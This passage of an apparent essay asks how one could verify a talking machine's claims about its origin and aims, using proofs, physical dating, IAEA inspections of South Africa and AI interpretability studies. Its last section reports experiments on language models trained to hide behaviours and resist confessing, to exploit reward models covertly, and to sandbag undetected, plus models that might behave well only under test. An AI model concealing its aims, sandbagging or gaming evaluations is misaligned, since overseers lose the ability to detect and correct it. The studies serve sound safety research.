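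The guarantee is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 ways of running the libraries' code, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs will finish without crashing or misusing memory, but they could still give wrong answers.

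Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that an AI-written proof applies only to the model of the program and the specification, which is the exact statement of what the program should do. They also argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work shifts to choosing the right specification. In *Updates*, the pseudonymous programmer gasstationmanager (2026) warns newcomers not to trust an AI-written proof just because Lean accepts the file, and recommends keeping the theorem statements separately and comparing the finished proof with them. Otherwise a machine could prove something slightly different from what we had asked.

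This precaution would matter even more with an alien machine. We would have to write the statement ourselves, or at least understand every definition in it. We should also worry more about mistakes in the checker. A much more capable machine might easily find a flaw that no human or present AI system has found, and write a false proof that exploits it. Running several independently written checkers would reduce this risk but not remove it.

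### If the machine handed over its own code

Suppose the machine tried to support its claim, "I wish you no harm," by giving us its complete program. We would not learn much just by reading it. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and the same difficulty affects most other questions about what programs will do. But the machine could also supply a proof about the program's behavior, which we would only have to check. We might verify, for example, that the program never sends a command to a certain weapon without a human code word.

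We would then want to know whether this program was the one speaking to us. A usurper could write a harmless program, prove that it was harmless and then run a different one. Customers of AI companies have a milder form of this problem, because they can't tell whether a reply came from the model they paid for or a cheaper substitute. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic solution, in which a company commits to a particular model and then proves that each response came from it.

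An alien machine might do the same, which would connect its words to the code but wouldn't show that the same code controlled everything else it did. The program that answered our questions might be like a company's press officer, who is pleasant and truthful but has no say in what the company does. To show that no other program controlled the engines, we would have to inspect the hardware. Cryptographic proofs of this kind also usually rely on certain calculations being too hard for a cheat to perform. That is a reasonable assumption about a dishonest company but a risky one about a machine from a much older civilization.

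We could not establish the machine's history from its code either. Its memory might contain a thousand years of loyal correspondence with its makers, but someone could have written all of it last week. A proof about the program would show what it would do with that memory, not whether the events happened.

The hardest part would be expressing "no harm" as a property that someone could prove. We would have to rule out in advance every harm that a machine might not count as one, such as the brain scanning and comfortable confinement mentioned earlier. The machine would also need to recognise a human and predict how its actions would affect one, and a proof would rely on a simplified model of the world in which those predictions were correct. We would do better to ask for narrow guarantees, such as a limit on where a probe can move or what it can transmit. We would learn little about the machine's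 values from them, but they could make it safer to deal with.

### Questioning two machines separately

Police question suspects in separate rooms so that they can't adjust their stories to each other. The same approach makes interactive proofs more powerful. Under the standard rules, which Grilo describes in *Lecture 6*, two speakers may agree on a strategy beforehand but may not communicate once the questions begin.

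Suppose two machines claim to have solved a puzzle with thousands of true-or-false unknowns and 1,000 conditions, each involving three of the unknowns. We pick a condition at random and ask the first machine for the values of its three unknowns. We ask the second machine for just one of those values, without saying which condition we picked. Then we check that the first machine's values satisfy the condition and that the two machines agree on the value they both gave.

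The second machine can't tailor its answer to the condition, so it has to answer as if from a fixed list. If the puzzle has no solution, any such list breaks at least one condition. When we pick a condition the list breaks, the first machine must either break it too or contradict the list. We would catch the lie at least once in 3,000 rounds on average. After 30,000 rounds, the machines would have less than one chance in 20,000 of escaping detection, and we would never need to see the whole solution.

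With two speakers, a checker can verify answers to every problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Researchers believe that NEXP is much larger than PSPACE. Speakers that share entangled quantum particles can coordinate in ways that ordinary speakers can't, which defeats some tests. In one game, they can win about 85 per cent of the time instead of 75. But later work showed that suitable tests remain reliable even when the speakers share entangled particles.

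All these results assume that the speakers can't communicate, which we could not easily establish for two alien probes. We might search for radio signals between them and miss a channel we didn't know how to detect. Timing would help, because if the probes were a light-hour apart and each had to answer within a minute, no message could pass between them in time, provided that nothing travels faster than light. But the questions for the two probes would have to be related, so we would have to prepare them together and then carry them to two distant stations. A machine that intercepted them on the way could tell both probes what to expect. We could make isolation likely, but we could not prove it to someone who suspected that the machines had abilities unknown to us.

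Two copies of an alien program would be easier to isolate, because we could run them in separate sealed rooms on computers we had built. Copies with the same aims might tell the same lie without conferring. This wouldn't weaken an interactive proof, which already allows the speakers to agree on a strategy in advance.

Separate questioning works in mathematics because no consistent set of answers can support a false claim, but a false history can be perfectly consistent. Two probes that had memorised the same invented account of their makers would agree about every detail, however cleverly we arranged the questions. Questioning them separately would expose a careless or improvised story, but their agreement would be good evidence only if the probes were independent.

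### Would alien alignment research be useful?

An alien civilization might have solved the problem of building machines that remain faithful. In *How useful would alien alignment research be?*, Hobson (2025) asked readers of the forum LessWrong to imagine aliens who are about to switch on a superintelligence that is friendly to them but has values very different from ours. Hobson then asked how much it would help if we could see all the aliens' source code and research notes.

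One commenter was very optimistic, thinking that much of the problem is aiming a superintelligence at any goal at all, and that a method for doing so could work for human goals as well as alien ones. Another thought the answer depended on how the aliens had done it. If they had designed the machine to work out and follow the values of whichever species built it, humans might get a very good result even by copying the design blindly. This could fail if the machine's way of learning those values depended on conditions on the aliens' planet. Hobson wondered whether adapting the code would take five minutes or ten years.

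The discussion assumes that the notes are genuine. If an alien machine gave them to us, copying them blindly would be the worst thing we could do, since a usurper could supply a design that served itself. We would have to sort the material by how well we could check it.

Theorems would be the safest part of the machine's message. A proof that some popular approach to alignment can't work would be valuable even if it came from a machine that had killed its makers. Such a machine might know better than anyone how safeguards fail. We could also repeat experiments on small AI systems of our own, and if a technique worked, we would have our own evidence for it. Even an unproved suggestion could save years of work by narrowing the search.

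A machine could still mislead us by choosing which theorems to give us. It might give us 50 correct results about one approach and none about that approach's fatal weakness. We would need to look for the weakness ourselves, and be suspicious if all the proofs supported one design. Knowing how to aim a superintelligence at a goal would also help anyone who wanted to aim one at a bad goal.

The complete design for a superintelligence would be the most tempting part and the hardest to check. The design could be flawed even if a small version passed every test, because the flaw might appear only in a larger version or in response to a signal we never thought to send. Proofs could rule out specific failures we had managed to define. For the rest, we would have to rely on the machine's word that the design was safe, as we would for its claim about its values.

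## Physical evidence: checking the speaker's identity and past

Mathematics can't show where a machine came from, but a machine that has crossed space should bear marks of the journey. Investigators could examine these marks whatever the machine told them. They would need to make sure it didn't come from Earth before trying to work out which star it came from.

### Is the speaker alien at all?

In 1996 Allen Tough founded Invitation to ETI, a website that invites any alien probe monitoring the internet to make contact. Over the next nine years, 75 messages arrived from people claiming to be extraterrestrial intelligences. Wang, in *Have We Got a Message from ETI?*, reports that most of these correspondents stopped writing when Tough mentioned scientific evidence. One offered to shut down all British television for a minute at 8 p.m. on 15 August 2001. Tough asked seven colleagues in Britain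 to watch, and kept the prediction out of the news so that no prankster could fulfil it. The claimant confessed beforehand to being a bored web designer in Birmingham.

Another claimant asked for a mathematical test. Tough found large prime numbers on websites, multiplied two of them and asked for the factors. The claimant factored a number of 40 to 50 digits within hours, failed on a second number and admitted to being a programmer in New Orleans. Wang points out that anyone monitoring Tough's computer could have seen which primes he had looked at. Tough also assumed that no computer of the time could factor a number of about 110 digits, although researchers had factored one of 155 digits in 1999. A test for superhuman ability works only if the testers know what humans can do, including what they can now do with AI.

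A claimant's manner is also a poor guide to whether the claim is true. Shuch and Tough (2007), in *Testing a Claim of Extraterrestrial Technology*, describe a man who said he could communicate with extraterrestrials electromagnetically. He struck Shuch and Tough as intelligent, lucid and sincere, but when they tested his claim in a laboratory, they found no evidence for it.

Astronomers who detected a signal would have a stricter procedure to follow. Besides the independent observations described earlier, the International Academy of Astronautics' declaration of June 2026 calls for a peer-reviewed report and a notice to the United Nations once the investigators agree that the source is extraterrestrial. Under the declaration, investigators should also keep tamper-proof records and store the data in at least two places. Michael Garrett, who chairs the academy's SETI committee, said in an academy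 press release (2026) that such care is needed partly because unverified claims could cause confusion or panic in an age of deepfakes and automated misinformation.

The declaration also asks scientists not to reply until international consultations have taken place through the United Nations and similar bodies. Nobody has yet settled how those consultations would work, and *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) lists the procedures among the work still to do.

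The declaration includes no test of whether a message is true, and its rule on replies would delay any test that involved questioning the machine. Even repeating a probe's echo back to it, as Bracewell imagined, would presumably count as a reply.

Independent observations would at least help locate the speaker. Two telescopes 10,000 kilometres apart would see a transmitter at the Moon's distance in directions that differ by about 1.5 degrees, three times the apparent width of the Moon. They would see no such difference for a transmitter at another star, so a hoaxer could not easily pass off a satellite's signal as one from a distant civilization.

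Natural signals can also be mistaken for messages from a speaker. In the 1920s, radio operators noticed echoes delayed by seconds or longer, and Bracewell mentioned them in 1960 as the kind of signal a probe might send. In 1974 Duncan Lunan proposed that a probe had sent them. Benford (2019) reports in *Looking for Lurkers* that researchers later found a better explanation, in which radio waves travel along channels in the Earth's magnetosphere.

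### What a probe is made of

If investigators could get a sample of a probe, they would need to rule out ordinary explanations for it. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (Pinault, Lacki and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for judging microscopic alien artefacts in lunar soil, and the same reasoning applies to larger objects. The standards ask whether a particle is anomalous, whether known natural or human processes could explain it, and, if not, whether the remaining evidence supports a technological origin. Laboratory contamination, debris from human spacecraft and rare minerals can all look strange. Pinault and colleagues therefore regard no single property as decisive and look for several independent ones that are very unlikely to occur together by chance.

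Isotopes, the heavier and lighter versions of an element, are among the most useful properties for tracing where an object came from. Each star system inherits its mixture of magnesium isotopes from the region where its star formed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Analysis of a Metallic Specimen* describes how scientists used this to test a piece of metal, mostly magnesium, supposedly from an alien craft that crashed in 1947. Heating and manufacturing shift the mixture in a predictable way, and the specimen's mixture was consistent with material from our solar system. Its lead matched ordinary lead on Earth and differed from lead on the Moon. The scientists concluded that somebody had made the specimen on Earth, although they couldn't trace who had owned it. Oak Ridge's *Analysis of an Aluminum Specimen* reports that metal linked to a strange event over Ohio in the 1990s was a common casting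 alloy, about 86 per cent aluminium and 12 per cent silicon.

Avi Loeb has proposed that tiny spherules from the Pacific seabed came from outside the solar system, but others suspect they are contamination from nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands. An Open University article suggests measuring the spherules' oxygen isotopes and looking for similar spherules near the test sites. Oxygen isotopes could also help identify material from other stars, since *Searching the Moon for Extrasolar Material* (2019) notes that our solar system's ratio of oxygen-17 to oxygen-18 is lower than the galactic average.

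A human hoaxer would find it very hard to produce a large probe with isotope ratios foreign to our solar system throughout. Familiar ratios would be harder to interpret, because an alien machine might have replaced its worn parts with metal from our asteroids. We wouldn't learn in either case whether the machine was faithful to its makers, because a machine that had overthrown them and seized their factories would build with the same metal.

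### How old it is

Humans have already sent out probes with a built-in clock. According to NASA's *The Golden Record Cover*, the cover of each Voyager record carries a small spot of very pure uranium-238, in which about ten atoms decay every second. Half the uranium will decay in 4.51 billion years, so a finder could calculate the spot's age by comparing the remaining uranium with its decay products. After 10,000 years, only about 1.5 atoms per million would have decayed. The finder could check the result against a map on the cover that gives the periods of 14 pulsars, spinning stars that slow down over time.

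Cosmic rays provide a second clock. These fast particles break up atoms in any material exposed to space, leaving rare isotopes such as neon-21 that build up over time. *Lunar Exploration as a Probe of Ancient Venus* (2020) shows how scientists combine such methods to study the Martian meteorite ALH84001. They use some elements to date when the rock crystallised, the ratio of potassium to argon to date violent shocks, and isotopes made by cosmic rays to find that it was exposed in space for about 15 million years.

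Cosmic-ray exposure ages don't always match the expected history. *Cosmic-ray exposure ages of fossil micrometeorites from mid-Ordovician sediments* (2014) compares the exposure ages of five grains with the time grains of their size should take to drift in from the asteroid belt. The measured ages were 140,000 to 510,000 years, but the predicted travel times were 900,000 to 1.8 million years. The grains may have started nearer to Earth, or larger bodies may have shielded them for part of the way.

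Surface pitting would be a rougher guide, because the number of pits depends on how much dust the probe met as well as how long it travelled. But a grain that hit the probe at a tenth of the speed of light would cause very different damage from one that hit at a few kilometres per second. The pits might therefore show whether the probe had made a fast crossing, unless it had since repaired its surface.

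Suppose a machine says that it left a star 30 light years away 10,000 years ago, took 3,000 years to get here and has orbited the Sun ever since. If it carried a uranium clock that started at launch, the results might be as follows:

| What really happened | Age from uranium | Cosmic-ray exposure of the hull |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's account is true | 10,000 years | 10,000 years |
| Humans built it last year | almost none | almost none |
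| It hid deep inside an asteroid after arriving | 10,000 years | 3,000 years |
| It replaced its hull on arrival | 10,000 years | 7,000 years |
| It killed its makers 5,000 years ago | 10,000 years | 10,000 years |

Measurements could rule out a recent hoax or catch the machine lying about its journey, but they can't distinguish the cases in the first and last rows, which are identical. The clocks date the metal but not the contents of the machine's memory. A forger might also add decay products to make the metal look older by the uranium clock.

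### Where it came from

Astronomers might notice an object's unusual path before anyone had a sample of it. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) lists acceleration that gravity doesn't explain, finely tuned swings past planets and apparently goal-directed movement as possible signs of a probe. It also suggests using spectra and polarised light to look for metal surfaces. But gas escaping from a comet can also cause acceleration that gravity doesn't explain, and an artificial object may be ours. Astronomers discovered 2020 SO in 2020 on an orbit much like the Earth's, and it turned out to be a rocket stage from 1966.

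If astronomers detected a probe as it approached, they could trace its path backwards and check whether it led to the star the machine named. This would be strong evidence of the direction it came from, but the machine might have changed course on the way. Stars also move, and one that travels at 20 kilometres per second relative to the Sun covers a light year in about 15,000 years. *Concepts for future missions to search for technosignatures* (2021) estimates that a star passes within a light year of the Sun about once every 100,000 years. If a probe made the short trip from such a star a million years ago, its home would now be more than 60 light years away.

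The orbit of a probe that has been here a long time might contradict its story. Benford recommends looking for probes on asteroids that share the Earth's orbital period, where they could watch us from nearby and find raw materials. One model suggests that asteroids stay in such orbits for only about 330,000 years on average. Kamo'oalewa, the one Benford finds most attractive, settled into its present orbit only about a century ago. If a machine there said it had watched us from that orbit for a million years, we would know something was wrong. If it said it had moved there recently, we might be unable to check. Another of these asteroids, Cruithne, passed close to Mars 2,500 years ago, so astronomers don't know where it came from.

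We could also look at the place the machine says it came from. If that is a planet 500 light years away, the light reaching us in 2026 left it in 1526. If the makers died out in 1600, no telescope on Earth could show it before 2100. The machine would have no later news than we do, because radio messages from its makers would also travel at the speed of light. Even if it was honest when it said "My makers are alive," it would know at most that they were alive 500 years ago, and would be guessing that they had survived since.

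If our telescopes found industrial gases in the planet's air and waste heat from its surface, this would confirm that the planet had technology and contradict any claim by the machine that its home was an untouched wilderness. But factories give off the same gases and heat whether they work for living makers or for the machines that replaced them. The machine might predict that a bright beacon would appear on the planet in 2031 because its makers had scheduled one long ago. If the beacon appeared, we would know that the machine had access to somebody's plans, but not whose. If we saw no industry, our telescopes might be too weak or the planet's technology might be very clean.

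### Testing a probe's records of Earth

A probe that had spent centuries near the Earth could tell us what it had observed of our past, which we could check much more easily than its account of its own history.

Facts we already know would be poor evidence. A machine that had read the internet could describe the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 and produce a convincing film of it. It could calculate the dates of ancient eclipses, as our astronomers do. Bracewell suggested that a probe might begin its message with a television image of a constellation. Anyone with a good star catalogue and a computer could make such an image, even one showing the sky as it looked from another star thousands of years ago.

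We would learn more by asking the machine to locate something nobody has found, such as a lost shipwreck or a buried town. Suppose it says there is a wreck in each of five small squares of seabed, when only one such square in a hundred contains one. The chance of getting all five right by guessing is one in ten billion.

Investigators should record the predictions in several secure places before anyone searches, and keep them secret so that nobody can plant evidence. They should also choose the regions themselves, because the machine might have planted evidence too. The target must be truly unknown, because if an archaeologist had marked the site on a computer but not yet published it, the machine could have read the file, just as a hacker could have watched Tough choose his primes.

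Even if the machine correctly located every shipwreck we asked about, it might have arrived last month and surveyed the seabed with better instruments than ours. To test for old records, we could ask when each ship sank and what it was carrying, since a recent survey could find a wreck more easily than it could date one. Divers could then recover coins and timber, and the tree rings would show roughly when the shipbuilders had felled the trees. If the machine was right about ships from 1200, 1500 and 1800, it would very probably have access to records covering those centuries.

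Those records might not be its own. It could have copied them from an older probe or taken them from one it had destroyed. A usurper could remember shipwrecks as accurately as a faithful machine, so passing this test would not show that the machine was candid about its values or that it wasn't preparing us for a later lie.

### South Africa's account of its own past

Humans sometimes have to verify what another party says about its own history. In 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear material and installations. The agency's member states asked it to verify that the list was complete. SIPRI (2023) describes the inspections that followed, and two other major campaigns in Iraq and Libya, from a participant's viewpoint.

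South Africa had secretly built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh. The president ordered their destruction in February 1990, and by September 1991 workers had melted down all the highly enriched uranium inside them. In the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Olli Heinonen notes that the initial inventory South Africa gave the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1991 did not mention the weapons programme. The inventory did include the uranium, which South Africa had melted into ingots and put in a safe, the inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls in an account published by PNNL, a US national laboratory.

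According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the inspectors visited every place they asked to see. They received operating and accounting records for the pilot plant that had made the highly enriched uranium, including its electricity consumption since 1980. Many of the records went back to the mid-1970s, although the rules required South Africa to keep them for only five years. Officials did withhold the shipping papers for some imported uranium, to protect the suppliers. In a later article, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos stressed how much the work had depended on South African cooperation.

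To test the list, the inspectors calculated a material balance. Natural uranium contains about 0.71 per cent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. An enrichment plant creates none of it, but separates the uranium into an enriched product and a depleted remainder. So the amounts must add up:

**uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted remainder + losses**

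An imaginary enrichment plant receives 10,000 kilograms of natural uranium, containing 71 kilograms of uranium-235. Its managers declare 50 kilograms of product enriched to 90 per cent, which accounts for 45 kilograms of the uranium-235. If nothing was lost, the other 26 kilograms must be in the 9,950 kilograms of depleted uranium, which should therefore be 0.26 per cent uranium-235. If inspectors measure only 0.20 per cent, about 6 kilograms of uranium-235 are missing, enough for almost 7 kilograms of undeclared product. But if the measurement is slightly wrong, there may be no missing uranium.

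The real inspectors faced this problem. The pilot plant's managers had measured their enriched uranium properly, but they had no formal programme for controlling measurements of the depleted uranium, which they considered nearly worthless. The inspectors found apparent discrepancies in the balances for this plant and for a larger one that made fuel for power stations. They found the pilot plant's declared production consistent with its electricity use, operating periods and transfers of material. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

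Before writing the 1992 report, the inspectors had followed up a piece of information and visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert. Their hosts showed them a metal building and said, perhaps truthfully, that the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took samples and found no evidence of nuclear tests. South Africa had never carried out a test there, but it had dug two shafts for tests in the 1970s. The report doesn't mention the shafts.

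On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and destroyed them. Officials had finished destroying most of the programme's secret documents the day before. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes the investigation that followed. Inspectors examined thousands more operating records and studied technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the pilot plant. They reduced the discrepancy in the plant's records to within the normal uncertainty for such records. They also traced the highly enriched uranium from the weapons back to the civilian inventory and matched identification numbers on surviving parts with the weapons' logbooks.

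South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into experimental devices, or of how workers had dismantled the parts of the first device. The IAEA therefore used careful wording, saying for example that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the amounts were consistent. According to the Belfer Center, the agency's safeguards statement for 2010 was the first to list South Africa among the countries where inspectors had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

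Inspectors could check that the list was correct by weighing and sampling the items on it. They also had to show that South Africa had left nothing out, which they couldn't do by measuring the listed items more accurately. "Correctness is not good enough," Perricos told PNNL. We would also need a complete account to check the claim "I serve them," because a machine could give us a thousand accurate facts about its service to its makers and leave out that it had killed them.

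Investigators of an alien machine would also lack most of what the inspectors had in South Africa:

- They would have nothing like the material balance. Uranium-235 has to go somewhere, but no physical quantity has to add up in an account of whether a machine was loyal.
- They couldn't visit the sites. The makers' planet might be thousands of years' travel away.
- They would have no independent records. South Africa's electricity figures and financial audits were not written for inspectors, whereas the machine would choose or could invent every document it gave us.
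- They would have few witnesses, and perhaps only one. The IAEA's inspectors interviewed staff from several organisations, who might have contradicted each other.
- They would have no tips from outsiders, such as the information that led the inspectors to Vastrap.

Even with all these advantages, the inspectors had not reported a weapons programme by the time de Klerk announced it.

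## Experiments on AI systems: do machines report their own training and aims correctly?

The inspectors in South Africa had to reconstruct a history that only the other party knew in full, and we would have to do the same with an alien machine. AI systems built on Earth are the only talking machines whose accounts of themselves anyone can check, because their developers know their history. Developers choose the data that shape a system's behaviour, so they can give it a secret habit, question it about itself and compare its answers with what they did to it.

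Most of the experiments use language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model consists of many layers of simple calculations. Developers train it to predict text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. While the model works on a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which researchers can read and alter.

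A machine can describe itself correctly without having examined itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its training taught it to say so. Lindsey therefore requires that an answer not only be correct but also depend on the fact it describes, so that if the fact were different, the answer would be too. If a probe was only reciting words that its makers wrote before launch, the origin claim, "My makers are alive and I serve them," would fail this requirement even if it was true.

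### Detecting a planted thought

Lindsey tested whether models could detect a concept that researchers had added to their activations. To find the pattern for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it received the request "Tell me about dust", then subtracted its average activations for the same request with other words in place of "dust". Adding this pattern to the model's activations in a later conversation makes it more likely to talk about dust. Lindsey told the model that researchers might plant a thought in this way and asked whether it detected one.

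Claude Opus 4.1, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, detected and correctly named the planted concept in about 20 per cent of trials, at the layer and strength that worked best. It had to report the detection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own output. In 100 trials with nothing planted, Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect a planted concept. Planting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. The most capable models in the study did best, so newer ones may do better.

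On these figures, a yes is much stronger evidence than a no. Zero false alarms in 100 trials suggests a true rate below about 3 per cent, so a correct detection is at least seven times as likely with a planted concept as without one. But if we count every other response as a no, we would get a no 80 per cent of the time with a planted concept and nearly 100 per cent of the time without one. That likelihood ratio of 0.8 should hardly change anyone's mind. If an alien machine had similar abilities and we asked whether anyone had tampered with its aims, an honest no would be almost no evidence that its aims were intact.

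The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, planting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent. Only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept itself.

Even the successful reports contained details that nobody could check. When Lindsey planted the concept "constellations" in Opus 4.1, the model named it correctly and added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing. Lindsey could verify that the model had detected and identified the concept, but warns that the other details may be invented. People tend to believe a witness who has just been right about something difficult, so an alien machine that reported one thing correctly could unintentionally mislead us about the rest.

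*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a 2026 follow-up, looked for the source of this ability in models whose parameters anyone can download. It reports that before fine-tuning, one model claimed to detect a planted thought about 40 per cent of the time when there was one and 42 per cent of the time when there wasn't, so its reports were useless. The developers of another model had published a copy from each stage of its training. In that model, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone did not produce it.

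The experimenters also traced part of the mechanism. Some internal components respond to the disturbance and switch off others that would otherwise produce the answer "No". This is good evidence that the model is detecting something and not just guessing well. But although its reports were informative when it answered as a chatbot, it described planted thoughts that weren't there when asked to write a scene in which an AI reports its internal state. We would not know whether an alien machine's usual way of speaking to us was more like the chatbot's answers or the story.

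### Knowing one's own habits

A planted thought lasts for one conversation, whereas the alien machine's claims would concern lasting aims and a long past. Some experiments come closer to testing such claims by asking models about their habits. *Looking Inward* (2024) describes models that learned to predict how they would respond in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same data could, which suggests that the data were not its only source of knowledge. When researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

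Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models have some access to behaviours they learned in training, and that larger models have more. Results have varied widely in more recent experiments. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. At first, the models often confessed readily when asked. By contrast, in *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models of three sizes with a different set of behaviours, and the models described their own behaviours correctly less than 10 per cent of the time without help.

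A model could also find out that it favours Russia by examining its own tendencies, even if it had no record of who trained it to do so. Similarly, an alien machine might be able to identify which orders it obeys but not whether the beings who give them are its original makers. Its claim that it serves them would then be much better supported than its claim that they made it.

### What a machine can detect but doesn't report

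A machine may have information about itself and still not report it. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested the suspicion that this training also taught models to deny having thoughts. In one model, the experimenters removed the pattern of activations that produces refusals. The model's detection rate for planted concepts rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent.

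The change also made the model's denials more useful. The original model said no in 89 per cent of trials with a planted concept, so its denials were almost uninformative. The altered model said no in 36 per cent of trials with a planted concept and 93 per cent of trials without one, so a no from it would cut the odds that a concept had been planted to about two-fifths of what they had been.

An alien machine's makers may also have trained it to affirm or deny things for their own reasons. If they had taught it never to discuss their weaknesses with strangers, a machine that followed its training would tell us they were thriving even if it knew otherwise.

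Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained models to keep this kind of silence, as a competent deceiver would. They first used an automated questioner to find prompts that drew out confessions. Another model rewrote the confessions to remove anything revealing, and the researchers trained their models on the rewritten answers. In a stronger version, they also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The models then confessed far less often but kept their hidden behaviours. A usurper with access to its own workings might be able to train itself in the same way.

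Shenoy and colleagues built nearly 700 models with known behaviours and used most of them to train an introspection adapter, a small addition to a model that makes it describe what it has learned. They then trained the adapter further to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones. When they attached it to the 56 AuditBench models, which had learned not to confess, it produced at least one correct description for 50 of them, so the information was already in those models. One could object that the adapter extracted the information and the models themselves never knew it, but investigators would want it either way.

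The adapter was less successful at explaining how a behaviour worked. Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on nine models that would answer harmful requests if both the request and the answer were in code. For seven of the nine, the adapter's reports, summarised by another program, revealed at least once that the model complied with harmful requests, but they never mentioned the code.

### What outsiders can find out

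In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind test of whether investigators could discover a model's hidden aim. Developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models for higher scores and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams who didn't know the aim to investigate, and three found the aim, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount.

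Shenoy and colleagues later attached their adapter to a reconstruction of this model. Out of 52 behaviours that exploited the reward model, the reconstruction reported 2 without the adapter and 16 with it. But it never reported trying to get high scores, the purpose behind all 52. So if an alien machine reported many small acts of disobedience, we should not assume that it would also report an aim such as overthrowing its makers.

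Teams of people are expensive, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used another AI as the investigator. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in some runs it had an additional tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the investigator could do | Runs that found the hidden behaviour |
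|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Also have the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Also have the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Also write the opening words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Also read records of the model's behaviour in standard test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Also push the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a helper program wrote a wide range of prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read or changed the activations did worse than the best prompting tools, so access to a machine's internals was not the main advantage in this test. But the best tools depend on controlling how the machine responds, and no speaker has to give its audience that control. We could not, for example, make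 a distant probe continue our text or speak as if it were one of us.

Success depended even more on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across the tools, the investigator found the behaviour in 51.3 per cent of runs with the easiest group of models, which had learned it from documents and received the weaker training not to confess. With the hardest group, which had learned it from demonstrations and received the stronger training, the investigator succeeded in only 22.2 per cent of runs, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Researchers had deliberately added a single behaviour to each model, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that aims which emerge more diffusely may be harder to find. An alien machine's aims would probably emerge in that way.

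The investigator did worse when the models were pushed toward honesty than when it only chatted with them. The pushed models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false confessions. Human interrogators have the same problem. If we pressured an alien machine and it confessed to killing its makers, we would have to ask whether a faithful machine would have confessed too.

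Some hidden behaviour has gone undetected by nearly every method. Jordan Taylor and colleagues created models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately perform below their abilities, and none of ten detection methods identified them reliably. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter did somewhat better. Some form of sandbagging appeared in 33 per cent of its answers about two of these models, compared with 15.8 per cent for models with other faults, so a single report of sandbagging is only about twice as likely when the model is a sandbagger.

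### How well developers can judge their own systems

AI companies have to assess systems in which nobody planted the aim they are worried about, so there is no answer to check against. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything they do and that the company doesn't know about. The argument has four supports:

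- Anthropic's experience with its earlier models.
- Experiments in which it designed training processes to produce misalignment.
- What it knows about how it trained the models in question.
- Tests of those models' alignment.

Anthropic rates hidden misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each of four lines of support alone, and as "very unlikely" based on all four together. Combining them is reasonable only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them might undermine several lines of support at once, and Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument.

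Outside evaluators have been cautious about such arguments. In March, the evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but considered several parts of the argument weak. METR agreed partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

In METR's October review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) again agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. They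 described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but removed nothing.

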